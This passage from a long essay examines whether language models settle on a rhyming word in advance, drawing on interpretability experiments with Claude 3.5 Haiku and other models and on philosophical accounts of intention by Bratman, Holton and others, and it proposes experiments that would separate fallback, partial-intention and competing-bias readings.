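Ma and Rui repeated part of this work on larger models. Besides patching the line break, they used the steering method from *What's the plan?* on Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. With both methods, only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme information at the line break. This supports the earlier findings about where steering works, but Ma and Rui measured only the final rhyme, so they didn't test the earlier results about the words before it.

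None of the three main studies steered a model with more than 32 billion weights. For commercial models, the best evidence of backward planning is still the examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku. These are persuasive but few, and outside researchers can't repeat the interventions because they lack access to Haiku's internal states.

The regeneration test without steering avoids this limitation because it uses only finished text. A tester could ask any chatbot for several hundred couplets, remove the first line and the last word of each, and ask the same model in a new conversation to fill in the missing last word. To reduce the effect of topic, the tester could compare couplets whose first lines differ only in the rhyming word, like the "fright" and "fear" prompts that Ma and Rui used for patching. If the model still completes the second lines with their original rhymes, it is choosing words that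 suit the ending, although the test can't identify the internal state responsible.

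## Measuring the influence of words the model did not choose

The tests so far have concerned either the word the model ends up writing or one that researchers inject. But when Claude 3.5 Haiku reached the line break after "grab it", features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active. The line ended in "rabbit", so "habit" was an *unchosen alternative*, a candidate that is active inside the model but doesn't appear in its text. To judge whether Haiku had settled on "rabbit", we need to know what effect "habit" had before the line ended.

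### Four things "habit" might do

Lindsey and colleagues describe Haiku as considering multiple possibilities well before it writes one, and Nainani and colleagues say that it plans ahead for two rhyming words. Such descriptions could refer to any of four findings, which require different experiments.

| Finding | How to establish it | Shown for "habit" in the carrot couplet? |
|---|---|---|
| "Habit" is active at the line break | Read the internal state there | Yes |
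| "Habit" takes over as the ending if "rabbit" is unavailable | Suppress "rabbit" and let the model finish the line | Yes |
| "Habit" affects how likely the line is to end in "rabbit" | Remove only "habit" and measure the probability of each ending | No |
| "Habit" affects the words before the ending | Remove only "habit" and measure the probabilities of the words along the line | No |

After researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote "a powerful habit" instead. We can't tell from this whether "habit" affected the original line, because a candidate that replaces the model's preferred word may have had no influence until that word was suppressed.

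Lindsey and colleagues did trace one of the words in between, "like". Working backwards from it, they found that the "rabbit" features at the line break promoted a group of features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". This links "like" to the word Haiku chose. They describe suppressing "habit" only together with "rabbit", so the separate contribution of "habit" is unknown.

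In their attribution graph, the candidate features at the line break strengthen the features that later make the model write "rabbit". If this is true of "habit" as well as "rabbit", then removing "habit" would make "rabbit" *less* likely, whereas we'd expect removing a rival to make it more likely. But this is only a hypothesis, because the graph treats the candidates as a group and describes the replacement model rather than the original.

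The steering experiments in *What's the plan?* and in Hanna and Ameisen's work can't settle the question, because they act on whole families of rhymes, and suppressing a sound weakens every candidate word that has it.

### Information about a path not taken

In a couplet, it's hard to list all the words a model might have been considering. *Internal Planning in Language Models*, by Muhammed Ustaomeroglu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, uses an artificial task in which the alternatives are known. The researchers trained small models that share GPT-3 Small's design to find paths through networks of up to 28 numbered nodes. The prompt lists the links between nodes in random order, and the model has to write a path from node 1 to node 2.

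Each network has two correct paths, such as 1–9–5–2 and 1–3–7–2. It also has one or two decoys, which start at node 1 and are as long as the correct paths but end somewhere else. The correct paths and the decoys share no intermediate nodes. Paths have two intermediate nodes in the short version of the task and four in the long version. When the model writes one correct path, the other is the unchosen alternative.

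Ustaomeroglu and colleagues wanted to know whether the model's internal states contain more information about the unused correct path than about a decoy. A prompt in the short version produces nearly 600,000 numbers inside the model, so they trained another network to summarise these as one of 256 codes. They then calculated the *mutual information* between this code and each path. For two variables A and B, this is

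I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. It is zero if the variables are independent, and it rises the more that knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. They used only prompts that the model had answered correctly, and reported the ratio

I(code; unused correct path) / I(code; decoy).

A ratio of 1 would mean that the code is equally informative about both. Some of the models had learned to predict only the next token, while others had also learned to predict later ones. All wrote their answers one token at a time.

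| Task | Training | Ratio | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short paths | Next token only | 7.60 | 92% |
| Short paths | Several tokens ahead | 6.29 | 88% |
| Long paths | Next token only | 1.45 | 60% |
| Long paths | Several tokens ahead | 1.82 | 85% |

All four ratios are above 1. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues call this *branch awareness* and conclude that it weakens as paths get longer. However, they measured short and long paths differently. For short paths, they compared the model's code with a code for the whole path. For long paths, they averaged over the individual nodes and left out many of the model's layers when summarising its states. Some of the drop from about 7 to below 2 could therefore come from this change in method.

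Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also measured the *planning horizon*, or how far ahead the prompt states contain information about the model's later decisions. When the models continued sequences from an artificial grammar, this information fell to about a fifth of its initial level by ten tokens ahead. It lasted longer in the path task. For short paths, the prompt states contained more information about the second intermediate node than the first, as we'd expect from a model that works backwards from the goal. But the researchers note that the second node may also be less uncertain.

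These results show that the model's states contain information about the unused path, but not that this information influences anything. The researchers didn't alter any internal states, and mutual information is symmetric, so it can't show what causes what. They say they use it for comparisons, not as a direct measure of planning. The model might work out both correct paths, pick one, and make no further use of the other. Information about the rejected path would still be there, because the states from the prompt don't change as the model writes. For the same reason, the state at a couplet's line break would still contain "habit" even if no later position used it.

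The path task also rules out one kind of influence by design. Once the model has written node 9, it can't reach the goal through nodes 3 and 7, so no intermediate node fits both paths. In a line of verse, however, the same words can fit more than one ending: "His hunger was" could lead to "rabbit" or "habit".

### Removing only the unchosen word

The most direct test of influence is to remove "habit" at the line break, leave "rabbit" alone, and measure what changes at every later token. A tester could do this as follows:

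1. Find the features for each candidate at the line break.
2. Set the "habit" features to zero there, and hold the "rabbit" features at their original values.
3. Give the model the line it originally wrote and record its probabilities at each token, with and without "habit".
4. Let the model write its own second line several hundred times in each condition, and compare both the endings and the words before them.

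Setting the features to zero is important because a negative value pushes the model away from a word, which could have effects that the word's absence would not. Lindsey and colleagues usually suppress a feature by giving it a negative value, as do Hanna and Ameisen. This is a good way to find out whether a feature can affect the output.

In step 3, the text is the same in both conditions, so a change at the last word must come from the altered state and not from different words earlier in the line. Step 4 measures the total effect, including any effect of changes in the earlier words, but it is noisier. With 500 lines in each condition and "rabbit" at around 70%, chance alone would often produce a difference of three percentage points. Step 3 avoids this noise because the tester can read the probabilities directly from the model.

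The tester needs to look at probabilities as well as the text. If the model always writes its most likely token, the probability of "rabbit" could rise from 70% to 90% without changing the text.

Two controls would help. The first is to remove another feature that is equally active at the line break but doesn't represent a candidate ending, which shows how much any disturbance of that size affects the output. The second is to remove "rabbit" instead of "habit", which shows whether the method can detect an influence at all. If removing "rabbit" changes nothing, a lack of effect from removing "habit" is uninformative.

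### Why comparing repeated runs isn't enough

It might seem easier to skip the intervention, run the model many times, and compare the lines that end in "rabbit" with those that end in "habit". Suppose that "rabbit" has a 70% chance at the line break and "habit" has the other 30%. The model starts the second line with "His" 80% of the time, which raises the chance of "rabbit" to 80%. Otherwise it starts with "A", which lowers it to 30%. These numbers are invented, but they have to be consistent with one another:

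0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.70.

In 1,000 runs, we would expect the following:

| First word | Runs | End in "rabbit" | End in "habit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "His" | 800 | 640 | 160 |
| "A" | 200 | 60 | 140 |
| Total | 1,000 | 700 | 300 |

About 47% of the lines ending in "habit" start with "A", compared with 9% of the lines ending in "rabbit". It looks as if the model had chosen "habit" in 300 of the runs and then picked an opening to suit it.

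That can't be what happened, because all 1,000 runs shared the same internal state at the line break. If that state contained a choice of "habit", it contained the same choice in the 700 runs that ended in "rabbit". The 800 runs that began with "His" also shared the same state at that word, and only later draws split them into groups of 640 and 160.

This argument covers only the text that the runs have in common. If the model writes the first line itself, or reasons in writing before it starts the poem, the runs can diverge before the line break, and the states there may contain different choices. Testers can avoid this by using a fixed prompt that ends at the line break. The model could also make a choice later without contradicting the argument. After drawing "A", it might pick "habit" and write the rest of the line to fit.

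The shared state can still influence the wording, because it helps determine the probabilities the program draws from. For example, "A" might have a 20% chance when "habit" is active but only 5% otherwise. Comparing runs can't reveal this, since "habit" is equally active in all of them, but removing "habit" can. The next table gives possible results for the same invented example.

| After removing "habit" | Chance of starting with "A" | "Rabbit" after "His" | "Rabbit" after "A" | "Rabbit" overall |
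|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 20% | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| Only the opening changes | 5% | 80% | 30% | 77.5% |
| Only the ending changes | 20% | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| Both change and cancel out | 10% | 75% | 25% | 70% |

If only the opening changes, "habit" had been making itself more likely by leading the model to start with a word that suited it. The test has to measure every token because, if both changes cancel out, a tester who checked only how many lines end in "rabbit" would wrongly conclude that "habit" had no influence.

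### What else could explain an effect

If a tester removes "habit" and "rabbit" becomes more likely, the increase may only reflect the fact that probabilities have to add up to 100%. Suppose the model gave "rabbit" 70%, "habit" 25% and all other words 5% at the end of the line. Deleting "habit" would raise "rabbit" to 70/75, or about 93%, even if the model's score for "rabbit" stayed the same.

To check for this, the tester can compare "rabbit" with some third word, such as "bit". At temperature T, the ratio of their probabilities is

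p(rabbit) / p(bit) = exp((s(rabbit) − s(bit)) / T),

which doesn't depend on the score for "habit". If the ratio stays the same, the rise in "rabbit" is only the result of having one fewer competitor.

Arithmetic of this kind can't explain a change at "like", because "habit" wasn't competing for that position. But "habit" and "rabbit" might compete inside the model. If the "habit" features partly suppress the "rabbit" features, removing "habit" would strengthen "rabbit", which would then strengthen the features for comparisons and make "like a" more likely. The wording would have changed because the favourite became stronger, not because the model had been preparing for "habit". Holding the "rabbit" features constant, as in step 2, prevents this, at least for the features the tester has found. Running the test with and without this restriction would show how much of the effect goes through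 the favourite.

The candidates might also overlap. "Rabbit" and "habit" sound nearly the same, and Lindsey and colleagues found features at the line break for words containing "ab". If the "habit" features partly represent that shared sound, removing them would also make "rabbit" less likely, which could hide the effect of competition.

Even features with opposite roles can overlap. Lindsey and colleagues compared the patterns that activate Haiku's features for synonyms with those that activate its features for antonyms, and found that every pair had a positive inner product, which means that they point partly in the same direction. If a tester has directions r for "rabbit" and h for "habit", they can subtract the overlap:

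h′ = h − ((h · r) / (r · r)) r.

Removing h′ instead of h leaves the model's state unchanged along the "rabbit" direction, but it may still remove something that both words depend on, such as a general tendency to rhyme. Candidates that sound different, like "accountant" and "bookkeeper", avoid this overlap in sound but still have similar meanings. Rival candidates will nearly always have something in common, since the same prompt made both plausible.

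Sometimes an active word helps the model produce the word it writes, instead of competing with it. Given "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", Haiku correctly continues with "27". Lindsey and colleagues found that the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards writing "9" and, because more of the calculation remains, also feed into the steps that produce 27. Removing these features would probably change the answer, but that wouldn't make "9" an alternative to 27. "Habit" could play a similar role if the model uses it to find other words that sound like it.

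The most interesting possibility is that the model really was preparing the line for two endings. In that case, removing "habit" should make the words that suit it less common. The tester can check this with the method used for backward planning, by giving the model the unfinished lines with all steering switched off:

P(habit | original words) > P(habit | words written after removing "habit").

A model could prepare for both endings in two ways, which we can distinguish by also removing "rabbit" and leaving "habit" alone. Suppose the model starts with "A" 5% of the time when only "rabbit" is active, 60% when only "habit" is, and 20% when both are. The last figure lies between the other two, so the model may simply be giving some weight to each ending. If it starts with "It" 10% of the time when either word is active alone, but 30% when both are, this would suggest that it favours "It" because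 that opening keeps both endings available.

### What counts as one alternative

All of these tests assume the tester knows which words count as separate alternatives. This can be hard to determine because models assign probabilities to tokens, and several tokens can begin the same answer.

*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a question whose correct answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. For the first token of its answer, the model gave a probability of 24.4% to "Saint", 11.5% to "St" and 13.1% to "C", all of which can begin an accepted name for the cathedral. The most likely token, at 31.2%, was "Mos", the start of a wrong answer. Always picking the most likely token would therefore produce a wrong answer, even though the model gave about half of the probability to tokens that can begin a correct one.

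A tester who treated each token as a separate answer would misread this case. "Mos" would seem the most likely answer, and "Saint" and "St" would seem to be two less likely ones. If removing "St" then made "Saint" more likely, the tester might think two answers were competing, when the model had only switched to another spelling of the same one.

To avoid this, Yeom and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the tokens that can begin an answer c:

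P(c) = Σ p(v), for every token v in S(c),

where S(c) is the set of those tokens. They tested nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models with between 0.8 and 72 billion weights on 3,000 short questions each. Depending on the model, between 16% and 47% of the wrong answers came when at least 20% of the probability was on tokens that could begin the correct one. They call these cases "commitment failures", but by "commitment" they mean the step at which the model writes its answer, which needn't involve settling in Bratman's sense.

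Adding up tokens can also go wrong in the other direction, because several answers can begin with the same token. In about 80% of the commitment failures, the model's first token fit the correct answer but the rest didn't. For example, the model might write "Adam Levine" when the answer is Adam Smith. The probability of "Adam" would count towards Adam Smith, although some or all of it may have belonged to other people named Adam. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate the probabilities of answers that share a first token.

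In the remaining 20%, the first token was already wrong. Yeom and colleagues compared 128 such failures in a 9-billion-weight Qwen model with 840 correct answers, using only cases where the correct answer had a total probability of at least 20% across its spellings. The most likely spelling of the correct answer averaged 26% in the failures and 78% in the successes. They attribute this difference to how the probability is spread across spellings, but the totals must have differed too. The wrong token averaged 44% in the failures, which leaves at most 56% on average for the correct answer, compared with at least 78% in the successes.

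How much splitting matters also depends on the model. When the smallest instruction-tuned Llama model failed, the most likely spelling had on average 76% of the correct answer's probability. In the 70-billion-weight version, the share was 99%, which left only about 1% for the other spellings. The larger model failed because it gave more probability to a wrong answer than to all spellings of the right one combined.

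Couplets have the same complication. If a model's vocabulary includes the fragments "rab" and "bit" as well as the whole word, it can write "rabbit" in two ways, so the probability of the word is at least

p("rabbit") + p("rab") × p("bit" after "rab").

If removing "habit" shifted some probability from the whole-word token "rabbit" to fragments that spell the same word, a tester who tracked only that token would wrongly conclude that the word had become less likely. Several features may also represent one word, so removing only one of them might leave the alternative largely intact.

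How to group the candidates depends on the question. "Rabbit" and "hare" could count as one alternative if the tester wants to know which animal the line is heading towards, but they have to be separate if the question is whether the model has chosen a rhyme for "grab it", because "hare" doesn't rhyme with it. The tester should decide on the groups before removing anything. Otherwise it would be easy to pick the grouping that makes an effect appear.

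## Whether influence from several candidates rules commitment out

Suppose a tester removes "habit" at the line break and finds that it had been affecting the line. Does this mean that the model wasn't committed to "rabbit"? In his interview with the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, Iwan Williams argues that it does. His argument has four premises, the last of which he leaves implicit, and a conclusion:

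1. To be committed to an option, an agent has to settle on it and rule out the incompatible alternatives.
2. At the line break after "grab it", representations of several possible end words are active at once.
3. All of these representations influence the words along the line and the word that ends it.
4. An agent hasn't settled on an option while incompatible ones still influence what it does.
5. So the representations bias the model towards certain endings without committing it to any of them.

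Williams compares this to planning a holiday. Someone can want to visit Denmark, Thailand and the USA, but she can't sensibly intend to be in all three at once. He also appeals to variation in a model's output. In his hypothetical example, the model runs ten times and ends the line with "rabbit" in seven runs and with another word in the rest.

He allows that researchers may find another representation that settles the question. But he suspects the problem is more fundamental, because these models always have many features active at once, and merely biasing the output may be enough for their tasks.

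The second premise is well supported for Claude 3.5 Haiku and this couplet. The third is unproven, because Lindsey and colleagues never suppressed "habit" by itself. Even if both are true, they may only describe the model before it commits to a word, just as people weigh several options before they choose. The state at the line break can't change later, so it would still contain "habit" even if the model committed to "rabbit" three words into the line. To show that the model never commits, a tester would have to find that later positions keep using "habit".

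### What varying outputs show

An agent can intend to do something without being sure to do it, as in Bratman's bookstore example, so three failures in ten runs don't rule out an intention to write "rabbit". This weakens the suggestion by the podcast's host, Sam Bennett, that sampling explains why a model can plan without being committed.

It matters why the failures happen. If a strike keeps Ruth from visiting her brother, we learn nothing about how firmly she had decided to go. But when the program draws "habit", it does so because the model gave it a substantial probability, which is more like Ruth going to the party because it still tempted her.

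However, how much the outputs vary also depends on the temperature, a setting outside the network. If varying outputs rule out commitment, turning down the temperature would seem to create commitment, even though the network's scores for the same text don't change.

One way to avoid this result is to say that only the network can be committed, in which case we should ignore the variation and look at the network's states and scores. Alternatively, we could treat the network and the sampling procedure as one agent. The random draws would then do the selecting, and once they had produced "like a starving", the agent would be unlikely to end on "habit". But being unlikely to end on a word isn't the same as having decided against it. If Ruth dithers until the last train to the party has gone, she can no longer get there, but that doesn't mean she has decided to do something else.

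### Why influence alone doesn't establish commitment

If influence were enough for commitment, a model would be committed to every candidate that affected its text. In Bratman's theory, desires influence what people do without settling it. For example, Ruth's wish to go to the party might lead her to look up the address before she decides whether to go.

Rejected options can also influence behavior. Someone who has decided to make a visit instead of going to a friend's party might buy the friend a present to make up for missing it. Similarly, a poet who has rejected "habit" might avoid writing "a powerful" because it would make readers expect that word. If a model worked like this, removing "habit" from it would change its wording, even though it had already ruled the word out. Testers should therefore check whether a candidate's influence makes that candidate more or less likely to appear.

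Some philosophers think intentions are less different from desires. *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (Sinhababu, 2013) defends the view that an intention is a desire paired with a belief. If this is right, there may be no separate act of settling to find, and a model in which "rabbit" reliably won out over "habit" would be a better candidate for having an intention than Williams's argument suggests.

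### The video-game player

Bratman's *Two Faces of Intention* describes an ambidextrous player who actively pursues two incompatible goals. He plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and in each he has to guide a missile into a target. The games are linked so that he can't hit both targets. If he hits one, both games end, and if he is about to hit both at the same moment, both games shut down and he hits neither. He knows this, but each target is hard to hit and there is a reward for hitting either, so he goes for both. He hits the first target.

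He hit the target intentionally, since he was trying to and his skill brought it about. But Bratman concludes that he didn't intend to hit either target in particular. If he had intended to hit the target he hit, he must have intended to hit the other as well, because he approached both in the same way. Having both intentions would have been irrational, since he knew that he couldn't hit both targets, yet there was nothing irrational about his strategy.

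This supports Williams in one respect, because each target guided one of the player's hands even though he wasn't committed to hitting it. Similarly, "rabbit" and "habit" could both guide a line of verse without the model being committed to either.

But the case doesn't show that a rival's influence always rules out commitment. Bratman's reasoning assumes that the player is rational and has no preference between the targets. A model might favour "rabbit" over "habit", and it is an open question whether rational norms apply to it at all. The player also has a separate hand for each target, while a model has to fit everything into a single line. Words that suit "rabbit" often make "habit" less likely, so the model can't pursue both for long without compromising.

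### Partial intentions

Richard Holton thinks people can have weaker intentions towards incompatible options. In *Partial Belief, Partial Intention* (2008), he proposes that a partial intention relates to a full intention much as a partial belief relates to a full belief. Archer, in *Do We Need Partial Intentions?*, quotes one of his examples. You have to return some library books today or renew them online, or the library will suspend your borrowing privileges. You plan to drop them off on your way home from a seminar, but you know you may be lost in thought and cycle straight past. Renewing them would require your laptop and a password you keep at home. So you set off with the books and the laptop in your bag.

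You can't both return and renew the books, but it isn't irrational to plan for both. Given those plans, it would be irrational to leave either the books or the laptop behind. Holton explains this by saying that you partially intend each. On his definition, an intention is partial if it is accompanied by at least one alternative intention designed to achieve the same end. Partial intentions don't have to be consistent the way full ones do, just as you can be 45% confident that it will rain and 55% confident that it won't.

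Archer objects that Holton has only described the kind of case that a theory of partial intentions is supposed to explain, and that ordinary intentions can already explain it. You fully intend to keep your borrowing privileges, and you intend to *try* to return the books and to *try* to renew them. You can try both even though you can't do both, and packing your bag is part of trying. Archer notes that Bratman treats the video-game player in a similar way.

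Holton had anticipated this answer and rejected it. He says that if you get home and find the books still in your bag, you never tried to return them. Archer replies that you can intend to try and then forget to, just as you can intend to kick a ball but have a stroke first. Archer seems right, since any intention can fail before you act on it.

In a review of Holton's later book, *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Ginet also thinks that full intentions are enough if we describe their contents correctly. He suggests that you intend to return the books if you remember and to renew them if you don't. In another of his examples, someone faces double doors that open in only one direction, but she doesn't know which, so she pushes one door and pulls the other. According to Ginet, she fully intends to do both and to open the doors by one of these actions.

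Archer considers a similar proposal, on which you intend to return the books and, if you don't return them, to renew them. He argues that this can't explain why you should take the laptop, because "If I don't return them, I renew them" is logically equivalent to "I return them or renew them", and returning the books is enough to make that true. But this seems to overlook that you know you may forget, and that a sensible contingency plan includes preparing for the contingency.

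None of the three accounts describes you as having settled on returning the books and ruled out renewing them. For the couplet, this matters more than which account is right. Holton's proposal could therefore support the claim that "rabbit" and "habit" are both something like intentions, but only if we give up the claim that the model has settled on one of them.

For all three accounts, it also isn't enough for two options to be active. Someone with partial intentions towards two plans might pack for both. Similarly, a model with partial intentions towards both words would prepare the line for both, for instance by choosing an opening that could lead to either. If "habit" was active but the model did nothing to prepare for it, Holton's account wouldn't apply.

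### Keeping a second option in reserve

Friedman and Duede reply to Williams that other candidates can still influence an agent after it has settled on one. They draw on recent work by the philosopher Paul on reasoning with a Plan B. Because plans often go wrong, people keep a fallback available, and this can affect how they carry out Plan A.

Suppose Ruth intends to take the train to her brother's city but knows there is also a coach. She books an early train so that she could still catch the coach if the train were cancelled. The coach has influenced which train she takes, but she has settled on the train. So an agent can settle on one option while incompatible options still influence what it does. The step from the experimental findings to Williams's conclusion relied on the premise that this is impossible.

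Another of Holton's examples shows that this kind of plan can include a full intention. A man wants to move a fallen tree from his driveway. He will try a crowbar, then a chainsaw, then dragging the tree with his car, and if all of these fail he will pay a removal service. Ginet argues that the man can fully and unconditionally intend to use the crowbar, because he intends to use each of the other methods only if the earlier ones fail.

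The existence of fallbacks doesn't show that "habit" is one, and Friedman and Duede don't insist on this interpretation of Claude. If "habit" is a fallback, it should take over mainly when the preferred option fails, whereas a competing bias should also win when the preferred option is still available. To test which interpretation fits, a tester could sample many second lines, cut each one off before the last word, ask people which lines "rabbit" would complete naturally, and then have the model finish each line.

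| Model (invented numbers) | Ends in "habit" when "rabbit" still fits | Ends in "habit" when "rabbit" no longer fits |
|---|---|---|
| "Habit" is a fallback | 2% | 85% |
| "Habit" is a competing bias | 30% | 85% |

We learn little from a high figure in the second column, because "habit" is one of the few rhymes left. The first column is more informative, but a low figure there might mean only that "rabbit" was the obvious ending for those lines, so the tester should choose lines that suit both words about equally well.

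### Commitment to a rhyme but not to a word

A model might be committed to something less specific than a word. Ruth could be committed to bringing her brother a present without having decided between a book and a bottle of wine. Both options would influence her while she shopped, but she would be no less committed to bringing a present. Likewise, a model could be committed to completing the rhyme while "rabbit" and "habit" competed as ways of doing so.

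In *Representation and Agency*, Nicholas Shea argues that we should require some unity of purpose before we explain an AI system's behaviour as that of an agent with real internal representations. Two words that would complete the same rhyme serve the same purpose, so by this standard competition between them would be less of a problem than competition between, say, finishing the couplet and abandoning it for prose.

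Some of the evidence fits this idea. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", Haiku still ended the line with a rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui showed that the state at the line break influences which family of rhymes the ending comes from, but not that it determines the word. However, the first line remains in the text, so a model could use "grab it" to find a rhyme when it needs one, without having settled on anything beforehand.

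Other results suggest that any commitment to rhyming is limited. Haiku ended its line with "green" when the researchers injected that word, although this broke the rhyme. But the injection was an artificial disturbance, and it might divert even an agent that normally keeps to its aims. The 14-billion-parameter model that Hanna and Ameisen tested rhymed only about 60% of the time without any such disturbance. It may have been aiming for a rhyme and failing to find one, but anyone who claims it was committed to rhyming would need evidence that this is what happened.

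The claim can also become trivial, because every model is committed to something if the description is broad enough. If a model ends its line with "rabbit" 70% of the time and "habit" 30%, we could say it is fully committed to ending with "rabbit or habit". The broader commitment is worth attributing only if it explains something that the separate words don't.

One test would use first lines whose most natural continuation doesn't rhyme. After "The baker took the loaves of bread", a model might be inclined to write about putting them on a shelf. If the early words of its second line instead lead towards a rhyme such as "spread", the need to rhyme has ruled out an ending the model would otherwise have favoured. The tester could confirm this by giving the model the same first line without asking for a rhyme and checking whether "shelf" returns.

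### Whether commitment comes in degrees

A model never reduces the probability of a word to exactly zero, so even after "The capital of France is" there is a tiny chance of "Berlin". If any chance of another word ruled out commitment, no model could be committed to any word. Williams's argument therefore works only if the other candidates have a substantial influence, and we have to decide how much influence is enough to rule out commitment.

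The question may not make sense for people, a puzzle the philosopher Colin McGinn discusses in *Degrees of Intention*. We can talk about somewhat intending to go to the gym, but making up your mind seems to be all or nothing, because it is hard to see what it would mean to decide only weakly to go swimming.

The two parts of commitment, stability and settling, may differ in whether they come in degrees. Stability clearly does, because some people abandon a plan at the first inconvenience and others only in an emergency. It is harder to tell whether settling does. Suppose Ruth strongly prefers the visit but hasn't made up her mind, while her sister, who has no preference between two films, has picked one. Only her sister has settled anything, even though Ruth's preference is stronger. Similarly, a 90% probability for "rabbit" might measure how strongly the model favours the word without showing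 that it has settled on it. Partial intentions don't help, since Holton defines them by the presence of an alternative and not by their strength.

It would be better to measure how far the influence of "habit" falls as the line goes on. A tester could remove "habit" from the line-break state and record how much this changes the model's scores for the two endings, first at the start of the line and then after each further word. If the effect dropped to a twentieth of its original size after the second word, it would be reasonable to say that the model had largely settled on an ending by then, even though some influence remained.

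The text itself can also cause such a drop. After "like a starving", "habit" has little influence because it no longer makes sense as the ending. The tester would need a partial line that could still end with either word, such as "His hunger was". If the influence of "habit" has collapsed even there, the text can't fully explain the drop.

### Unspoken words in human speech

An unchosen option might leave traces even after a genuine choice. Psychologists have found that words people never say can become active as they speak. In *Lexical Selection and Phonological Encoding During Language Production*, Peterson and Savoy (1998) studied objects with two common names, such as a couch, also called a sofa. Participants usually named the picture they saw. On some trials, a printed word appeared on the picture shortly after the picture itself did, and they had to read that word aloud instead.

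People who would normally say "couch" read "count", which begins with similar sounds, faster than an unrelated word. They also read "soda", which sounds like "sofa", faster, so the sound of the name they weren't going to use had become active too. When the printed word appeared later, only "count" was still read faster.

Peterson and Savoy took this to mean that the sounds of both names become active before the speaker finishes selecting one. Levelt, Roelofs and Meyer (1999), in *A Theory of Lexical Access in Speech Production*, held that speakers prepare a word's sounds only after selecting it, but suggested that people may briefly select both names when the names are almost interchangeable. Neither explanation involves a rejected word that stays active. The effect for "soda" also faded, which suggests that the competition between near-synonyms ends before people speak.

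A later experiment separates the choice from the activity more clearly. Morsella and Miozzo (2002), in *Evidence for a Cascade Model of Lexical Access in Speech Production*, showed people overlapping green and red pictures and told them to name only the green one. They were faster when the two names sounded alike, as "bed" and "bell" do. The participants knew from the start not to name the red picture, but its name still affected them. They had settled which object to name, though perhaps not yet the word for it.

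A word can also stay active after the speaker abandons it. In *How Lingering Representations of Abandoned Context Words Affect Speech Production*, Tydgat, Diependaele and colleagues (2012) had people start to name a picture and sometimes swapped it for another. People named the second object faster when it was related in meaning to the first, even if they hadn't yet said any of the first name. The abandoned word, or at least its meaning, was evidently still active.

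These experiments suggest that influence from a rival isn't always a sign of indecision, since we'd still say the participants intended to name the green picture. But the rival affected how quickly people spoke, by a fraction of a second, whereas Williams is concerned with rivals that affect which words the model writes along a whole line. If Morsella and Miozzo's participants had regularly said "bell" when asked to name the bed, we would doubt that they had settled on "bed".

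### Doubts about reading intentions from internal states

Friedman and Duede's reply to Williams is part of a broader criticism. Researchers often look for a state with the right features and then call it a belief, a desire or an intention. Friedman and Duede argue that this method is too fragile, because different mental states can look the same in a narrow test. One of their examples is the difference between believing something and merely accepting it as a basis for action. A lawyer might accept that her client is innocent while she prepares the defence, without believing it. Belief and acceptance would both guide what she does and fit with her other assumptions. To tell them apart, we would have to see how she behaves when the evidence or the practical stakes change. Friedman and Duede doubt that existing probes can make such fine distinctions.

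One recommended approach is to start by observing behaviour in varied conditions. For a language model, this means changing its training or standing instructions, the kind of request, the tools available to it and how much of the earlier conversation it can use. Research on fish that sense their surroundings with electric fields illustrates the benefit. Scientists first tested the fish with signals that covered the whole body. They later observed how the fish caught prey and realised that prey produce more localised signals, which led them to a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

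Couplets may be a poor place to look for a model settling on one word in advance, since very little depends on whether a line ends in "rabbit" or "habit". Bratman thinks that people settle things in advance largely so that they can coordinate. Settling early would likewise be more useful to a model in a task where later steps depend on an early choice, so failing to find a settling state in couplets wouldn't show that models never have one.

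However, observing behaviour can't replace interventions, because two models could write the same lines with the same frequencies even if "habit" shaped the wording in only one of them. Friedman and Duede accept that research on internal states can produce important results. Their criticism weakens the claim that a state is an intention more than the claim that it affects the text.

Goldstein and Levinstein take beliefs, desires and intentions to require both internal representations and suitable dispositions to act. In their preprint, they argue that language models satisfy key conditions from several philosophical theories of representation, including those based on information, causes and structure. They conclude that models have robust internal representations but leave open whether they have robust dispositions. On this approach, a "rabbit" feature could be a genuine representation without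 being part of an intention. Showing that it is part of an intention would require evidence that it guides the model consistently across many kinds of requests.

Williams also co-wrote *Artificial Artists and their Intentions*, which is more favourable to the idea that AI systems can have intentions. The paper considers three kinds of intention that philosophers have thought necessary for creating a work of art, and concludes that all three may arise in at least some generative models. This is compatible with his argument about the couplet, because he thinks a state can resemble an intention in some ways and not in others.

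### What evidence would favour each position

The positions imply different results if a tester removes "habit" at the line break, holds "rabbit" constant, and uses unfinished lines that suit both words.

| Position | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| The model is biased towards several words and committed to none | "Habit" affects the wording throughout the line and often wins even when "rabbit" fits just as well |
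| The model partially intends both words | The model prepares for both, for example by favouring openings that keep either ending available |
| The model has settled on "rabbit", with "habit" as a fallback | "Habit" may affect the wording, but it rarely ends the line unless "rabbit" stops fitting |
| The model has settled on a rhyme but not on a word | The words compete freely, but the model avoids likely endings that don't rhyme |
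| The model has settled on "rabbit", and "habit" is a leftover | "Habit" is readable, but from some point on, removing it changes almost nothing |

The same model could fit more than one row. It might be committed to a rhyme and also partially intend each of two words that would complete it. It could also behave differently in different poems, so a tester would need to examine many couplets before describing what the model generally does.

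None of these results would identify the separate settling state that Williams thinks researchers might still find. Such a state would have to block the influence of "habit" while leaving the "habit" features active. Strengthening "rabbit" would not be enough, because the "rabbit" features already do that. A tester who had found a possible settling state could remove it and the "habit" features separately and together.

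| Probability of ending in "rabbit" (invented numbers) | "Habit" present | "Habit" removed |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate settling state present | 97% | 98% |
| Candidate settling state removed | 65% | 92% |

Removing "habit" makes a difference of 1 percentage point when the candidate state is present and 27 points when it is absent, so the state seems to keep "habit" from competing. The state could still be just another feature for "rabbit", so the tester should check whether the same state also does this for unrelated pairs of words, such as "accountant" and "bookkeeper".

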